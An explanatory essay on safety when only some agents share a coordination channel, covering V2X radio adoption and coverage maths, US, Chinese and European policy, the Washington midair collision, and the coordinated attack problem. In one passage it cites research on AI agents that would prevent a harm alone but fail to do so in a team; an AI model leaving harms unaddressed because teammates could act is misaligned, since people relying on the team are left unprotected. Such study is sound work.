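# Safety when only some agents share a coordination channel

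## Mixed fleets and what a shared channel does

A coordination channel is any shared means by which agents exchange warnings, intentions or rules. It can be a radio band on which cars broadcast their positions, a data link between two airliners' collision-avoidance computers, or a group chat that several AI agents read while they work on one program. Agents that use a channel usually share their space with others that cannot use it, such as older cars, pedestrians, light aircraft, or software written before the channel existed. A mixed fleet is a population in which only some agents are on the channel. Its safety depends on what the channel achieves among the agents on it and on how those agents act around the others.

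Cars with and without V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio began sharing European roads in 2019, when Volkswagen put the technology into the Golf 8. V2X radio carries messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. The 2019 date is from *Guidance for day 2 and beyond roadmap* (2021) by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research bodies. New cars replace old ones slowly, and pedestrians may never join. *ROBOPOL* (2025), which proposes robot traffic police that gesture to people and send radio messages to cars, assumes that nobody can guarantee that every person on the road owns a V2X device, knows how to use it and always carries it switched on.

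### Who is on the channel

A member is an agent that can send and receive on the channel, such as a car with first-generation European V2X. The car broadcasts its position, speed and heading between one and ten times a second. When its systems detect a danger, such as a stationary vehicle, it broadcasts a separate hazard warning. Other members can forward that warning across the area where it matters, and the sender can repeat it for as long as the danger lasts.

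Non-members cannot use the channel, but they may still be reachable some other way. For the V2X band, non-members include cyclists and drivers of twenty-year-old hatchbacks. *Proposition of Augmenting V2X Roadside Unit to Enhance Cooperative Awareness* (2023) separates road users who lack the radio but have another connection to the same service, such as a cellular link, from those with no connection at all. Cameras can detect the unconnected ones, but only electronic road signs can warn them, and road authorities cannot put signs everywhere.

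A non-responding member is on the channel but does not act on what it receives. In a near-collision over Japan in 2001, and again in the collision at Überlingen in Germany in 2002, pilots flew the opposite way to the manoeuvre shown on their displays, according to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. On the road, a car can fail to respond without anyone making a mistake. The European specifications fix what a car must send but leave the receiving side to each manufacturer, so a car can receive a hazard warning and have no function that shows it to the driver. Non-responding members cause difficulty for the agents around them because their transmissions look exactly like those of members that will respond.

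The adoption rate, which engineers often call the penetration rate, is the share of the population that are members. If 30 of the 100 cars on a stretch of road have working V2X radios, the rate there is 30%, whatever the national rate is.

Agents that share a channel can differ in what they send and what they can receive. On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. One controller was handling both on two radio frequencies. Homendy (2026), who chairs the US accident investigation board, testified on its behalf in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that every pilot could hear the controller, but helicopter and airplane crews could not hear each other. The helicopter crew therefore could not hear the airliner's crew accept a late change of runway. Aircraft can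 also broadcast their positions with equipment called ADS-B Out and receive other aircraft's broadcasts with ADS-B In, but the helicopter was not broadcasting and the airliner had no ADS-B In. The board concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because radar was tracking the helicopter anyway and the airliner's crew could not have received the signal.

An adoption rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts sending or receiving. Designers can also separate the two deliberately. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which cars outside the usual vehicle-to-vehicle exchange still receive its safety broadcasts.

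### Awareness, coordination and norms

Agents can use a shared channel for awareness (where I am, what I see), coordination (you go left, I go right) and norms (rules that all members follow). Leaving some agents off the channel harms each of these in a different way.

A warning helps any member that receives it in time to use it, whatever the rest of the traffic does. A non-member neither receives warnings nor sends them, but it does not disrupt communication between members. Members can also make up for some of the missing information. In the second phase of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's plan, cars and roadside units broadcast the objects that their cameras and radars detect, so a driver can learn of a pedestrian behind a corner or an old car behind a truck. The pedestrian still receives no warning about the cars.

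Coordination requires a reply from the other agent. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a standard from an engineering society, distinguishes sharing an intent, such as a planned trajectory, from seeking agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge. A car can use another car's intent without replying, so sharing intent is close to sharing awareness, but an agreement needs both sides. A member that meets a non-member therefore has to act on an assumption about what the non-member will do. It needs a fallback mode, which is a way of behaving around agents that are not on the channel or have stopped answering. The simplest fallback is to give way. *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (2017) notes that cooperating cars can always treat unequipped ones conservatively, but may then yield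 so often that drivers come to dislike the system. It also describes a less obvious option. If an unequipped car is following an equipped one towards a crossing, the system can tell the equipped car to wait, which makes the car behind wait too.

In coordination, mistakenly believing that an agreement exists is more dangerous than assuming there is none. A driver who swerves left because they wrongly believe the other car has agreed to go right is in more danger than a driver who expects nothing and slows down.

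Whether a norm achieves its aim depends on which agents comply, so just counting them can mislead. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) defines a norm as a set of constraints on agents' behaviour and gives a small example in which four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. The norm requires an agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The aim is for every agent to repeatedly get all the resources it needs.

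The norm is sure to succeed only if *a*, *b* and at least one of *c* and *d* comply. If *a* ignores it, *a* can hold the printer forever and *b* never gets a full set. If *b* ignores it, *a* can be blocked in the same way. If only *a* and *b* comply, *c* and *d* could each hold a scanner and leave *b* without one. At 75% adoption, the norm therefore succeeds if the one agent that doesn't comply is *c* or *d*, but can fail if it is *a* or *b*.

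Norms also differ from the other two uses in that they can work without any message at the moment of danger. A driver with no radio still keeps to the correct side of the road, having learned the rule years before. But a member can also receive a rule and break it. Ågotnes and colleagues list non-compliance that is accidental, as when the message with the rule never arrives, deliberate, out of self-interest, or irrational, as with a computer virus. A designer who controls only part of the population can try to enforce the rule through that part. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* studies this approach, using reliable agents to punish those who deviate. The approach assumes that the other agents respond to incentives, so it can't prevent violations caused by a broken radio.

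### An obstacle beyond a bend

A two-lane road curves round a wooded hillside, and drivers in the curve can see only 60 metres ahead. Car A comes round slowly, finds a fallen tree across its lane, stops and broadcasts a hazard warning on the shared channel. Cars B and C are coming up behind at 80 km/h, still out of A's sight, and only B is on the channel.

Suppose that C's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and that the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 80 km/h, C needs about 69 metres to stop. It has only 60, so it hits the tree at roughly 40 km/h. If it had entered the curve at 73 km/h, it would have stopped just in time. B gets a warning several hundred metres before the bend, so it only has to ease off the accelerator.

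In the table, a car "knows" something if its driver or its software has the information.

| Car | Knows | Does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, member, at the tree | The tree is there, and a warning has gone out | Whether B received the warning; whether C exists |
| B, member, approaching | If the warning arrived, that there is a tree ahead; if C is within view of its sensors, that C is there | Whether A will stay or leave; whether C's driver has noticed anything |
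| C, non-member, approaching | Its own speed, and that the road bends | That there is a tree, or that anyone has sent a warning |

A may well be receiving B's routine position broadcasts, which show that B is near but not that B has the warning.

If A can squeeze past the tree, it has to choose between driving on and staying to warn others. If it leaves, other members can still forward its radio warning, but the warning does not reach C. Hazard lights, a warning triangle or a person waving at the roadside would reach C, but all of them require someone to stay. If A waits in its lane, however, C has less distance to stop in, because A is between C and the tree.

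B has to decide how hard to brake and whether to do anything about C. If C is behind B, B's brake lights warn C's driver without a radio, and B holds C back by slowing down, much as the equipped car does at the crossing. Sudden braking would create another danger, since C's driver can see no reason for it. If C is in front, B's braking doesn't help C, and B can only use its horn and headlights. Only B might work out that C is uninformed, because B's camera shows a car that is sending no messages. A cannot see C, and C's driver does not know that a warning was sent.

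C only has to decide how fast to enter a blind bend. The safe speed is the one that would be right if no warnings had been sent.

### Two opposite errors

This can go wrong when each agent assumes that the message has got through and that somebody else is dealing with the problem. A sends its warning and drives on. B receives the warning, slows down for its own sake, and assumes that A's message has also warned the other traffic. Neither has done anything strange, but nobody has warned C, which arrives at 80 km/h. Social scientists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI agents that would prevent a harm when working alone but fail to do so in a team.

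The Washington controller was in a similar position. The helicopter crew had told him they had the airliner in sight and would keep clear of it themselves, so he expected them to do so and turned to other traffic. About 17 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the airliner. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds as he spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew answered that they had the traffic in sight, which was the reply the controller expected. According to Homendy, the crew did not know a collision was imminent.

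The opposite error is to act when another agent already has. Often this is only redundant action, a protective step that another agent may already be taking. For example, B's driver stops and walks back up the road with a warning triangle, unaware that A's driver has already put one out. This wastes some time and perhaps exposes B's driver to some risk on foot. Conflicting action is worse because the second step cancels or worsens the first. If B pulls up beside A to help, the two cars block both lanes, and C no longer has a gap to steer into. Two aircraft on a collision course make the same mistake if they both climb.

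A single lost message can cause either error. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui et al., 2026) simulates agents that search a disaster area and must reach survivors before a deadline. Each agent takes the most urgent task it can complete in time, skipping any that, as far as it knows, a teammate has claimed or a free teammate is closer to. If one agent sets off for a survivor and its claim does not reach a second agent, the second may waste a trip to the same survivor. Or it may pass over a different survivor because it wrongly believes the first agent is free and closer, so nobody goes to that survivor.

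The remedies conflict because agents that are readier to act leave fewer survivors and fewer C's without help, but also duplicate more work and get in each other's way more often. Whether an agent should act itself or may leave the matter to another depends on how likely the other is to have the message, how likely it is to respond, and whether a second action would do harm or merely be wasted.

### Where the evidence comes from

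Engineers of vehicle radio networks study how many dangerous encounters a channel covers when only some vehicles use it, and whether messages arrive in time. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out what a sender can know about who received a message. Aviation has decades of experience with collision-avoidance equipment that must deal with aircraft that lack it and crews that do not follow its instructions. Traffic researchers study automated and connected vehicles among human drivers, mostly in simulation.

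Game theorists study how drivers change their behaviour when only some of them get warnings. For example, *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026) models how accidents change as the fraction of drivers with the equipment grows. In the newest field, researchers experiment on teams of AI agents, where they can control the channel message by message. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), they deliver a message, hide it, delay it or replace it with a placebo, and compare what the receiving agent does. *Sanzaru* (2026) sets puzzles for teams in which different agents hold the information, the means of communication and the authority to act, so an agent has to work out which teammates can receive what it sends.

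## How many encounters a partly adopted channel covers

A V2X radio can warn its driver about another car only if the other car is transmitting. If a quarter of the cars on the road have the radio, both cars will have it in only about one in sixteen random encounters. Roadside transmitters, shared sensor data and legal mandates are all ways to cover more encounters.

### Both cars need the radio

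Suppose that a share p of vehicles are members of the channel and that vehicles meet at random, so whether one is a member does not depend on whether the other is. Both vehicles are then members in p × p = p² of encounters. Exactly one is a member in 2p(1 − p) of them, because the member can be either vehicle. Neither is a member in the remaining (1 − p)².

China has a large government programme for vehicle radio. In *China C-V2X* (2026), TechInsights put the share of vehicles with the radio at around 4% in 2025 and forecast about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its mandates.

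| Adoption rate | Both members | Exactly one | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (China, 2025) | 0.16% | 7.68% | 92.16% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 25% (China, 2030 forecast) | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 71% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

At 4% adoption, both cars have a radio in one encounter out of 625. If the forecast comes true, adoption will grow about sixfold and coverage 39-fold, but in 15 encounters out of 16 at least one car will still lack a radio. Covering half of all encounters requires 71% adoption. The share of all cars on the road with a radio may have been below 4% in 2025, because market analysts often count new cars sold and TechInsights may have done the same.

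Mixed encounters, in which a member needs its fallback mode, become more common as adoption rises from 4% to 25%, and start to decline only once adoption passes 50%.

When a share p of cars have the radio, a driver who has it will find that a share p of the cars they meet have it too, so at 4% adoption it can help in one of their encounters out of 25. Across the whole fleet, including drivers without the radio, it can help in a share p² of encounters. This matters when reading claims about what the technology could achieve. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) has estimated that it could help avert about 80% of crashes in which the driver is not impaired, and *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, repeats that figure. If all of those crashes were between two cars that both needed the radio, then at 25% adoption it could help avert about 5% of crashes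 in which the driver is not impaired.

Some agents may also be able to send on the channel but not receive. This was true of most vehicles in a large American trial that began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012. Bezzina and Sayer (2015), in *Safety Pilot Model Deployment*, list a planned fleet of 2,836 vehicles, of which 2,450 carried a box that broadcast the vehicle's position and speed but gave its driver no warnings. Only the other 386 could warn their drivers. The boxes were included to give those 386 vehicles something to detect, and they raised the number of detectable vehicles more than sevenfold.

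If t is the share of vehicles that transmit and r is the share that both transmit and receive, at least one of the two drivers can get a warning in r(2t − r) of encounters. If 4% of cars have full radios and nobody else transmits, that share is again 0.16%. If another 21% of cars carry send-only boxes, it rises to 1.84%, more than eleven times as much, although no additional driver can receive a warning. The boxes also seem to work about as well as full radios for warning other drivers. Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) found in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* that forward-collision alerts in Ann Arbor were no less accurate when the other vehicle had only a box. However, the owner of a box pays for warnings that other people receive. The Ann Arbor organisers paid participants $200 each.

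### Clustering, lost messages and relays

Members do not meet at random, because they live in particular towns and rich districts have more new cars than poor ones. Suppose that 4% of a country's cars are members, but all of them drive in one fifth of its places, where they make up 20% of traffic. Both cars are then members in 4% of encounters there and in none elsewhere, or 0.8% nationally, which is five times the 0.16% expected if cars met at random. In general, if each place has the same number of encounters and cars mix at random within it, national coverage equals the square of the average adoption rate plus the variance of the rate between places. Uneven adoption therefore raises national coverage, but only the places with members gain.

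The Ann Arbor organisers used this deliberately in choosing whom to recruit. They first planned to recruit only employees of the university's health system, who would gather at one site every day. Computer modelling of the local traffic and discussions with the evaluators changed their minds, because commuters to a single hospital mostly travel in the same direction and would have had few encounters with crossing or oncoming traffic. They instead recruited families at the six public schools in the test area, whose trips start and end all over it, and then added staff from the health system and the engineering college.

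Getting enough encounters was harder for heavy trucks. Two delivery companies used specially equipped tractors in their normal work, but the tractors met too few other equipped vehicles, so the researchers' own drivers eventually drove them on prescribed routes twice a day at rush hour. A truck that spends its day outside the cluster of equipped vehicles gets almost no benefit from them, however many there are in town.

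For the second six months, the organisers chose drivers for the most fully equipped cars based on where participants had driven in the first six. These drivers received 3.2 alerts per 1,000 miles, compared with 2.8 for the earlier group after Nodine and colleagues excluded many false intersection alerts. The evaluators attribute the increase to this selection, but it is only about 14%, and the engineers had changed the warning software between the two periods, so it's weak evidence of how much clustering can raise the alert rate.

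Two members can also meet without either receiving the other's messages. If a single broadcast arrives with probability 50% and a car sends ten a second, the chance that at least one arrives within a second is 99.9%, provided that the losses are independent. Often they aren't, because a hill or a lorry that blocks the first message will probably block the next nine. Faulty equipment also causes persistent losses, and both cars' radios must work for the encounter to be covered. If one radio in ten is out of order, two members with working radios meet in (0.9p)² of encounters instead of p², a loss of 19%.

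Relaying helps when something blocks the direct path. If ten cars are positioned to relay a message, the chance that at least one is a member is 34% at 4% adoption and 94% at 25%. But a relay only carries messages between members, so it can restore coverage lost to an obstacle but can't raise coverage above p², the share of encounters in which both cars are members.

Members can be warned about a stationary hazard, such as the fallen tree beyond the bend, even though it has no radio. The first member to reach the tree is on average the 25th car at 4% adoption and the fourth at 25%. Once that car has reported it, every later member can get the warning for as long as the sender, other cars or a server keep the message available. The share of drivers warned about a long-lasting hazard therefore comes close to p, and some of the harm from low adoption falls on members who arrive before anyone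 has reported the hazard.

### Warnings about cars that have no radio

The same reasoning applies to moving hazards if something other than the hazard can report its position. Suppose one particular driver needs the warning, such as a driver about to pull out in front of a motorcycle. That driver must be a member to receive it, which has probability p. If the channel also carries reports of every non-member nearby, the motorcyclist doesn't have to be a member, and coverage rises from p² to p (from 0.16% to 4% in the Chinese case, and from 6.25% to 25% in the forecast). If either driver could prevent the crash alone, coverage rises further, to 2p − p², or 43.75% at 25% adoption.

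A roadside unit, which is a radio on a pole or a traffic signal, can broadcast the positions of everyone at a junction if it has a camera or radar attached. In Cleveland, the transit authority put radios on 24 buses and roadside units at three junctions, and alerted drivers when a pedestrian on the crossing was in the bus's path. According to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), drivers' reaction time fell from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. A bus turning at 20 km/h travels about 1.7 metres in the time saved.

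The gain from roadside units depends on where they are. If they monitor the places where a share s of encounters happen, the driver who needs a warning can get one in p[s + (1 − s)p] of encounters. At 4% adoption, monitoring the places with 10% of encounters more than triples coverage, from 0.16% to 0.54%. A city can equip its worst junctions first. Based on USDOT's cost ranges, the radio, its installation and a signal controller upgrade cost between $4,100 and $26,250 per junction, before any cameras. A vehicle radio costs $1,450 to $12,800 with installation, though these prices come from pilot projects, not mass production.

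Collective perception, the second phase of the European plan, does the same job with the members' own cameras and radars. How much this adds depends on the number of other cars, k, that can see the hazard. Suppose that each vehicle is a member with probability p and that members always report what they see. The channel then misses the hazard only if the hazard and all k cars that can see it are non-members. The driver who needs the warning must also be a member to receive it, so the warning reaches the driver in a fraction p[1 − (1 − p)^(k+1)] of encounters.

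With five other cars observing, this gives 0.87% at 4% adoption, about five times p², and 20.6% at 25% adoption, where the ceiling is 25%. With one car observing, the figures are 0.31% and 10.9%. With none, they are just p². Collective perception therefore helps most in dense traffic and adds nothing when two cars are alone. These numbers are upper estimates, since real sensors miss things and two cars behind the same truck have the same blind spot.

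American cars may not have enough radio spectrum for collective perception messages. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, asked whether vehicles needed more than 30 megahertz, the Institute of Transportation Engineers replied that applications relying on these messages "will likely be lost" without more. In *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the FCC answered that 30 megahertz is enough for basic safety services. Both can be right, but a car reports only itself in a basic safety message, and those are the messages that the square law limits.

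Several pilot projects have measured how drivers respond when a roadside unit or a control centre supplies the warning. In Columbus, Ohio, warnings on a display raised compliance with school-zone speed limits from 18% to 56%. Wyoming retrofitted about 320 trucks, patrol vehicles and snowplows for a highway with severe ice and wind. More than half of the drivers slowed down after a winter weather alert. The rest were either already going slowly enough or ignored it.

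Tampa also tested forward-collision warnings that pass directly from car to car, so both cars needed the radio. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) reports that the pilot included about 1,000 cars and that the rate of forward-collision conflicts fell by 9%.

These results cover reaction times, speeds and near misses, and USDOT collected them in a briefing that promotes the technology. The results from Cleveland, Columbus and Wyoming are fair evidence that drivers respond to warnings about things without radios. None of the pilots provides much evidence about crashes, which are too rare for trials of this size to measure well.

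### Why coverage stayed low in the United States

In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for vehicle communication using DSRC (dedicated short-range communications), a relative of Wi-Fi with a range of about 300 to 500 metres. Over the next two decades USDOT gave out more than $800 million in related research grants, and by September 2022 transport agencies in 38 states held licences. But GAO found that few carmakers had produced cars that could exchange safety messages. The number of licences is also a poor guide to use. In early 2025 the FCC counted 124 active licensees and still called deployment over the past two decades "extremely sparse".

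USDOT meant the Ann Arbor trial to test the technology on ordinary roads. In the trial, 127 people drove cars with built-in systems for about six months each, and another 293 drove their own cars with add-on warning devices for a year. The radios worked, and Nodine and colleagues found no case in which the system failed to give a forward-collision alert when it should have.

False alerts were the main problem. Only about a third of forward-collision alerts in the built-in systems concerned a vehicle that was actually in the car's path. For stopped vehicles the share was 10%, probably because those alerts came from further away, where the software placed the other car in a lane less accurately. In the first six months, 61% of intersection warnings were false because vehicles on overpasses and ramps triggered them. After a software change, 6% were false. Covering an encounter is therefore useful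 only if the software can also tell whether the other car is in the same lane or the next one.

The trial was still encouraging enough for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, to announce in February 2014 that it would go ahead with vehicle-to-vehicle communication for light vehicles. In January 2017 it proposed requiring the radio in all new light vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

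By then carmakers had a second radio option, C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), which emerged in 2017. It comes from mobile-phone technology, but cars can use it to exchange messages without a phone network. In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and kept 30 for vehicles, to be used only for C-V2X. It reasoned that the promised DSRC services had not materialised in 20 years, that other technology could provide the safety features, and that the public would gain from faster Wi-Fi. Transport groups sued, and in August 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

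The spectrum had been nearly unused, but the square law would also lead us to expect little use when installing the radio is voluntary. Changing the radio made the few existing members' equipment obsolete. GAO asked 23 organisations in the transport sector about the aftermath, and 18 said that more information about USDOT's strategy could help. A carmaker choosing equipment for a late-2020s model had good reason to wait.

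The FCC settled the technical rules in November 2024 and gave DSRC two more years. According to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), nobody may register a new DSRC roadside unit after February 11, 2025, and existing units lose their authorisation on December 14, 2026. As of early December 2026, the December 14 deadline had not changed.

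American deployment is now mostly at the roadside. A $60 million federal programme is paying for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah, each of which must pass a live demonstration to get money for the next phase. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes the Texas demonstration on July 14, when drivers in a storm could barely see the traffic lights but still received the signal status by radio. Utah held its demonstration in August, and Arizona planned one for later in the year. Both completed demonstrations included carmakers' own vehicles, so the roadside units can communicate with factory-built radios as well as add-on boxes.

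The equipment lists show how far this approach has moved from cars warning cars. A USDOT presentation describes one project with 2,437 existing and planned roadside units and 215 vehicle radios, all for buses, snowplows, emergency vehicles and other fleets. The Arizona project in Maricopa County plans 750 roadside units and 400 vehicle radios, also only for fleets. With so few radios among so many cars, two vehicles with radios will almost never be on a collision course. The projects can instead help at junctions, such as by giving an ambulance a green light or warning a bus driver about a pedestrian.

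### Members that cannot hear each other

DSRC and C-V2X radios do not interoperate, so a car with one cannot read messages from a car with the other. If a share a of vehicles has DSRC and a share b has C-V2X, two cars can communicate in a² + b² of encounters. With a common radio, the share would be (a + b)². The difference, 2ab, is the share of encounters in which both cars have a radio but cannot communicate.

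If 25% of agents adopt a channel but are split evenly between two incompatible radios, coverage is 3.1% of encounters, half the 6.25% it would be if they all used the same radio. More generally, when a total adoption rate p is split equally among n incompatible groups, coverage falls to p²/n. An adoption rate that counts everyone with "V2X" together doesn't show this loss.

Choosing a single technology doesn't fully solve the problem, because C-V2X comes in successive releases. The company Autotalks told the FCC that releases 14, 15 and 16 cannot communicate with one another, and asked for rules that name specific releases. But the Institute of Transportation Engineers expected release 16 to add to release 14, with the older equipment probably staying in use. The FCC named no release, and said it expected the industry to make sure that all equipment can communicate, whatever its maker or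 age.

That leaves room for better radios later, but what happened with DSRC could also happen again on a smaller scale. If Autotalks is right and carmakers move to release 16 without keeping release 14 alongside it, each new model year will add cars to the release 16 group while the release 14 group shrinks. Fitting both would presumably cost more per car but would keep the older cars on the channel.

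The old DSRC radios in cars show what happens to people who adopted a standard that was later replaced. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it could not switch off its vehicle units remotely and planned to replace them at night. The FCC prescribed no method for dealing with leftover units, which it expected to cause little interference because they would have fewer and fewer roadside units to communicate with. An owner who does nothing may therefore have a car that still broadcasts its position, but in a format that new C-V2X cars can't read, so they can't distinguish it from any other non-member.

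Roadside equipment can bridge some of the gap, but only where it has been installed. During the transition, the FCC let licensees run both kinds of roadside system in parallel, so that each kind of car could at least get warnings from the junction. Engineers at a US highway administration laboratory have also worked on linking direct radio with messages sent over a mobile network. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) reports a Michigan demonstration in which equipment from different companies, using both kinds of connection, worked together.

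### Getting past the first buyers

Suppose that a radio able to communicate with every other car would be worth $1,000 to a driver over the life of a car, and that it costs $300. At an adoption rate of p it is worth about $1,000 × p, because only that share of the cars the driver meets can use it. At 4% it is worth $40, and a sensible buyer declines. The radio pays for itself only once adoption passes 30%. Below that level adoption stays low because it is low, and above it almost everybody wants one. (The dollar figures are invented, but the threshold exists for any device whose value grows in this way and which costs something.)

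The buyer also leaves something out of the calculation. When a new member joins a fleet that already has M members, it creates M new pairs that can communicate, and each pair has two drivers in it. If both benefit equally, half of the gain goes to people other than the buyer. (This leaves aside any change in how people drive once some of them have warnings, which could shrink the gain or even reverse it.)

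A mandate for new cars removes the threshold, since nobody has to choose to go first, but coverage still grows slowly. If cars last 15 years and owners replace an equal share of them each year, a third of the fleet has the radio five years after the mandate begins, and both cars have it in 11% of encounters. After ten years, 67% of the fleet has the radio, and both cars have it in 44% of encounters. Coverage reaches half of all encounters in the eleventh year. People tend to drive newer cars more, which would bring these dates forward somewhat.

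A government may also pick the wrong radio. The American proposal of 2017 relied on DSRC, so had it passed, millions of cars might now carry a radio that the FCC is about to retire. But the FCC justified its decision by pointing to two decades of little use, which would have been much harder to argue with millions of DSRC cars on the road. The conflict between the two agencies' policies probably did the most damage. The proposal to require DSRC was still formally pending when the FCC took away most of the radio's spectrum.

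China has tried to make the radio worth having by building roadside units first, so that each buyer has something to connect to from the first day. After six years of policy support, it has more than 11,000 units and full coverage in 20 cities, but this has not been enough to persuade most carmakers to include the radio. TechInsights counts fewer than 30 mass-production models with it, and its forecast of 25% depends especially on a requirement for cars that can drive themselves in some conditions.

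Europe has relied on carmakers to adopt the radio voluntarily. Volkswagen made it standard on the Golf 8, so customers didn't have to decide whether it was worth buying. A large manufacturer can partly solve the first-buyer problem alone, because its cars meet each other. If one company made a tenth of all cars and put the radio in every one, each owner could communicate in a tenth of encounters before any rival joined. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety stars, also encourages adoption by awarding rating points for connected hazard warnings. A carmaker benefits equally from these points whether or not other cars have the radio, so it has a reason to adopt early.

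Japan has its own V2X band at 760 megahertz, which Toyota has used in cars sold there since 2015. European cars such as the Golf use a radio from the same Wi-Fi family as DSRC. Drivers lose nothing from this difference because cars rarely travel between the two regions, but carmakers can't spread the cost of one radio over their worldwide sales.

Cloud-based warnings don't need the special radio. A car, a road authority or a work crew reports a hazard over an ordinary mobile connection, and a server passes it on to nearby vehicles and phones. USDOT reports that such alerts in Connecticut cut hard braking by 80% and the risk of collision with roadside workers by up to 90%. Indiana saw a similar fall in hard braking when it sent warning trucks ahead of queues at roadworks. Drivers there could see the warning on the truck as well as get it through their navigation systems, so the trucks also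 reached drivers outside the channel, and nobody can tell from the total how much the digital alert added.

Cloud reporting has the same problem as incompatible radios if each carmaker keeps its reports to itself. Suppose five brands each account for 10% of cars. If their servers don't exchange data, a report from one car can reach another in 5 × (10%)² = 5% of pairings. If they do, it can reach another in (50%)² = 25%. Sharing between brands multiplies coverage by five without anybody buying a new car, which makes it about the cheapest improvement available.

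Relaying warnings through a phone network and two companies' servers works best for hazards that last, such as a fallen tree, a queue or a road crew. If the relay takes two seconds, a car at 80 km/h travels 44 metres before the warning arrives, which is too late if a car 40 metres ahead brakes hard. The two cars still need a direct link for that, so the share of these encounters covered is again the square of the share of cars that have one.

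## What a sender can know about who received a warning

Even if both cars have working radios, car A at the fallen tree cannot tell whether its warning has reached car B. It could ask for a reply, but then B would not know whether the reply had reached A. Often this doesn't matter, since B can slow down safely whatever A knows. It matters when two agents have to act together and acting alone is worse than doing nothing, as when one car pulls out because it believes another has agreed to make room.

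### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the difficulty in 1978 with a story about two generals, and Halpern and Moses worked out how general it is in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals, here called North and South, have made no plan. They can communicate only by messenger, the enemy may capture the messenger, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

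General North sends General South the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. North doesn't know that it arrived, and South won't attack without it, so she waits for an acknowledgement. South sends one, but he knows that North is waiting for it and can't tell whether it has arrived. North receives it and sends an acknowledgement in turn, but she can't tell whether hers has arrived either. Each further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt, so the generals never attack, even if the enemy captures none of their messengers.

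To prove that no cleverer exchange would help, suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message gets lost. The plan therefore works with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number can't be zero either, because then South would never have heard of the attack.

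The generals lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds one level, and a joint attack needs every level. Halpern and Moses prove a broader theorem for any system in which communication is not guaranteed, meaning that messages may stop arriving at any moment and an agent that has heard nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has either. In such a system, a group can have common knowledge of a fact only if it would have had it without any messages.

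Agents can avoid the theorem's limit if they share a clock and have a prior agreement. If, before they parted, the generals had agreed to attack at dawn, they would have needed no messenger. Rules of the road work the same way, since the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers before any reaches the junction. But nobody can agree in advance about a tree that fell this morning, and a non-member may never have learned the channel's rules.

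People also get common knowledge from public announcements. Suppose two children each have a muddy forehead and can see the other's but not their own. Their father tells them both together that at least one of them is muddy, which each can already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then realizes that the other would have said yes if they had seen a clean forehead, so both say yes when he asks again. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out. A siren or a flashing road sign comes close to such an announcement, but separate radio messages do not.

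Uncertain timing is a problem even if every message arrives. If a message takes either no time or exactly one second, each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the generals never reach every level. If their clocks agree, a timestamp solves this, because one second after the stated time both know that the message has arrived. A timestamp doesn't help if messages can get lost.

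### A hundred confirmations and still no attack

If only one messenger in a hundred goes missing, North could attack after sending her message, without being certain it arrived, and South could attack on receiving it. They would nearly always attack together. Morris and Shin (1996) show in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that this is the best plan if communication is reliable enough and both generals simply follow orders, as two computers with the same designer would. But agents that decide for themselves may not follow it.

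*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies players who must each choose for themselves after exchanging confirmations by e-mail. In Morris and Shin's version, the players are again the generals. The enemy is prepared with probability 10%, and only North knows whether it is. If it is unprepared, North's computer sends South a message, South's computer automatically confirms it, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

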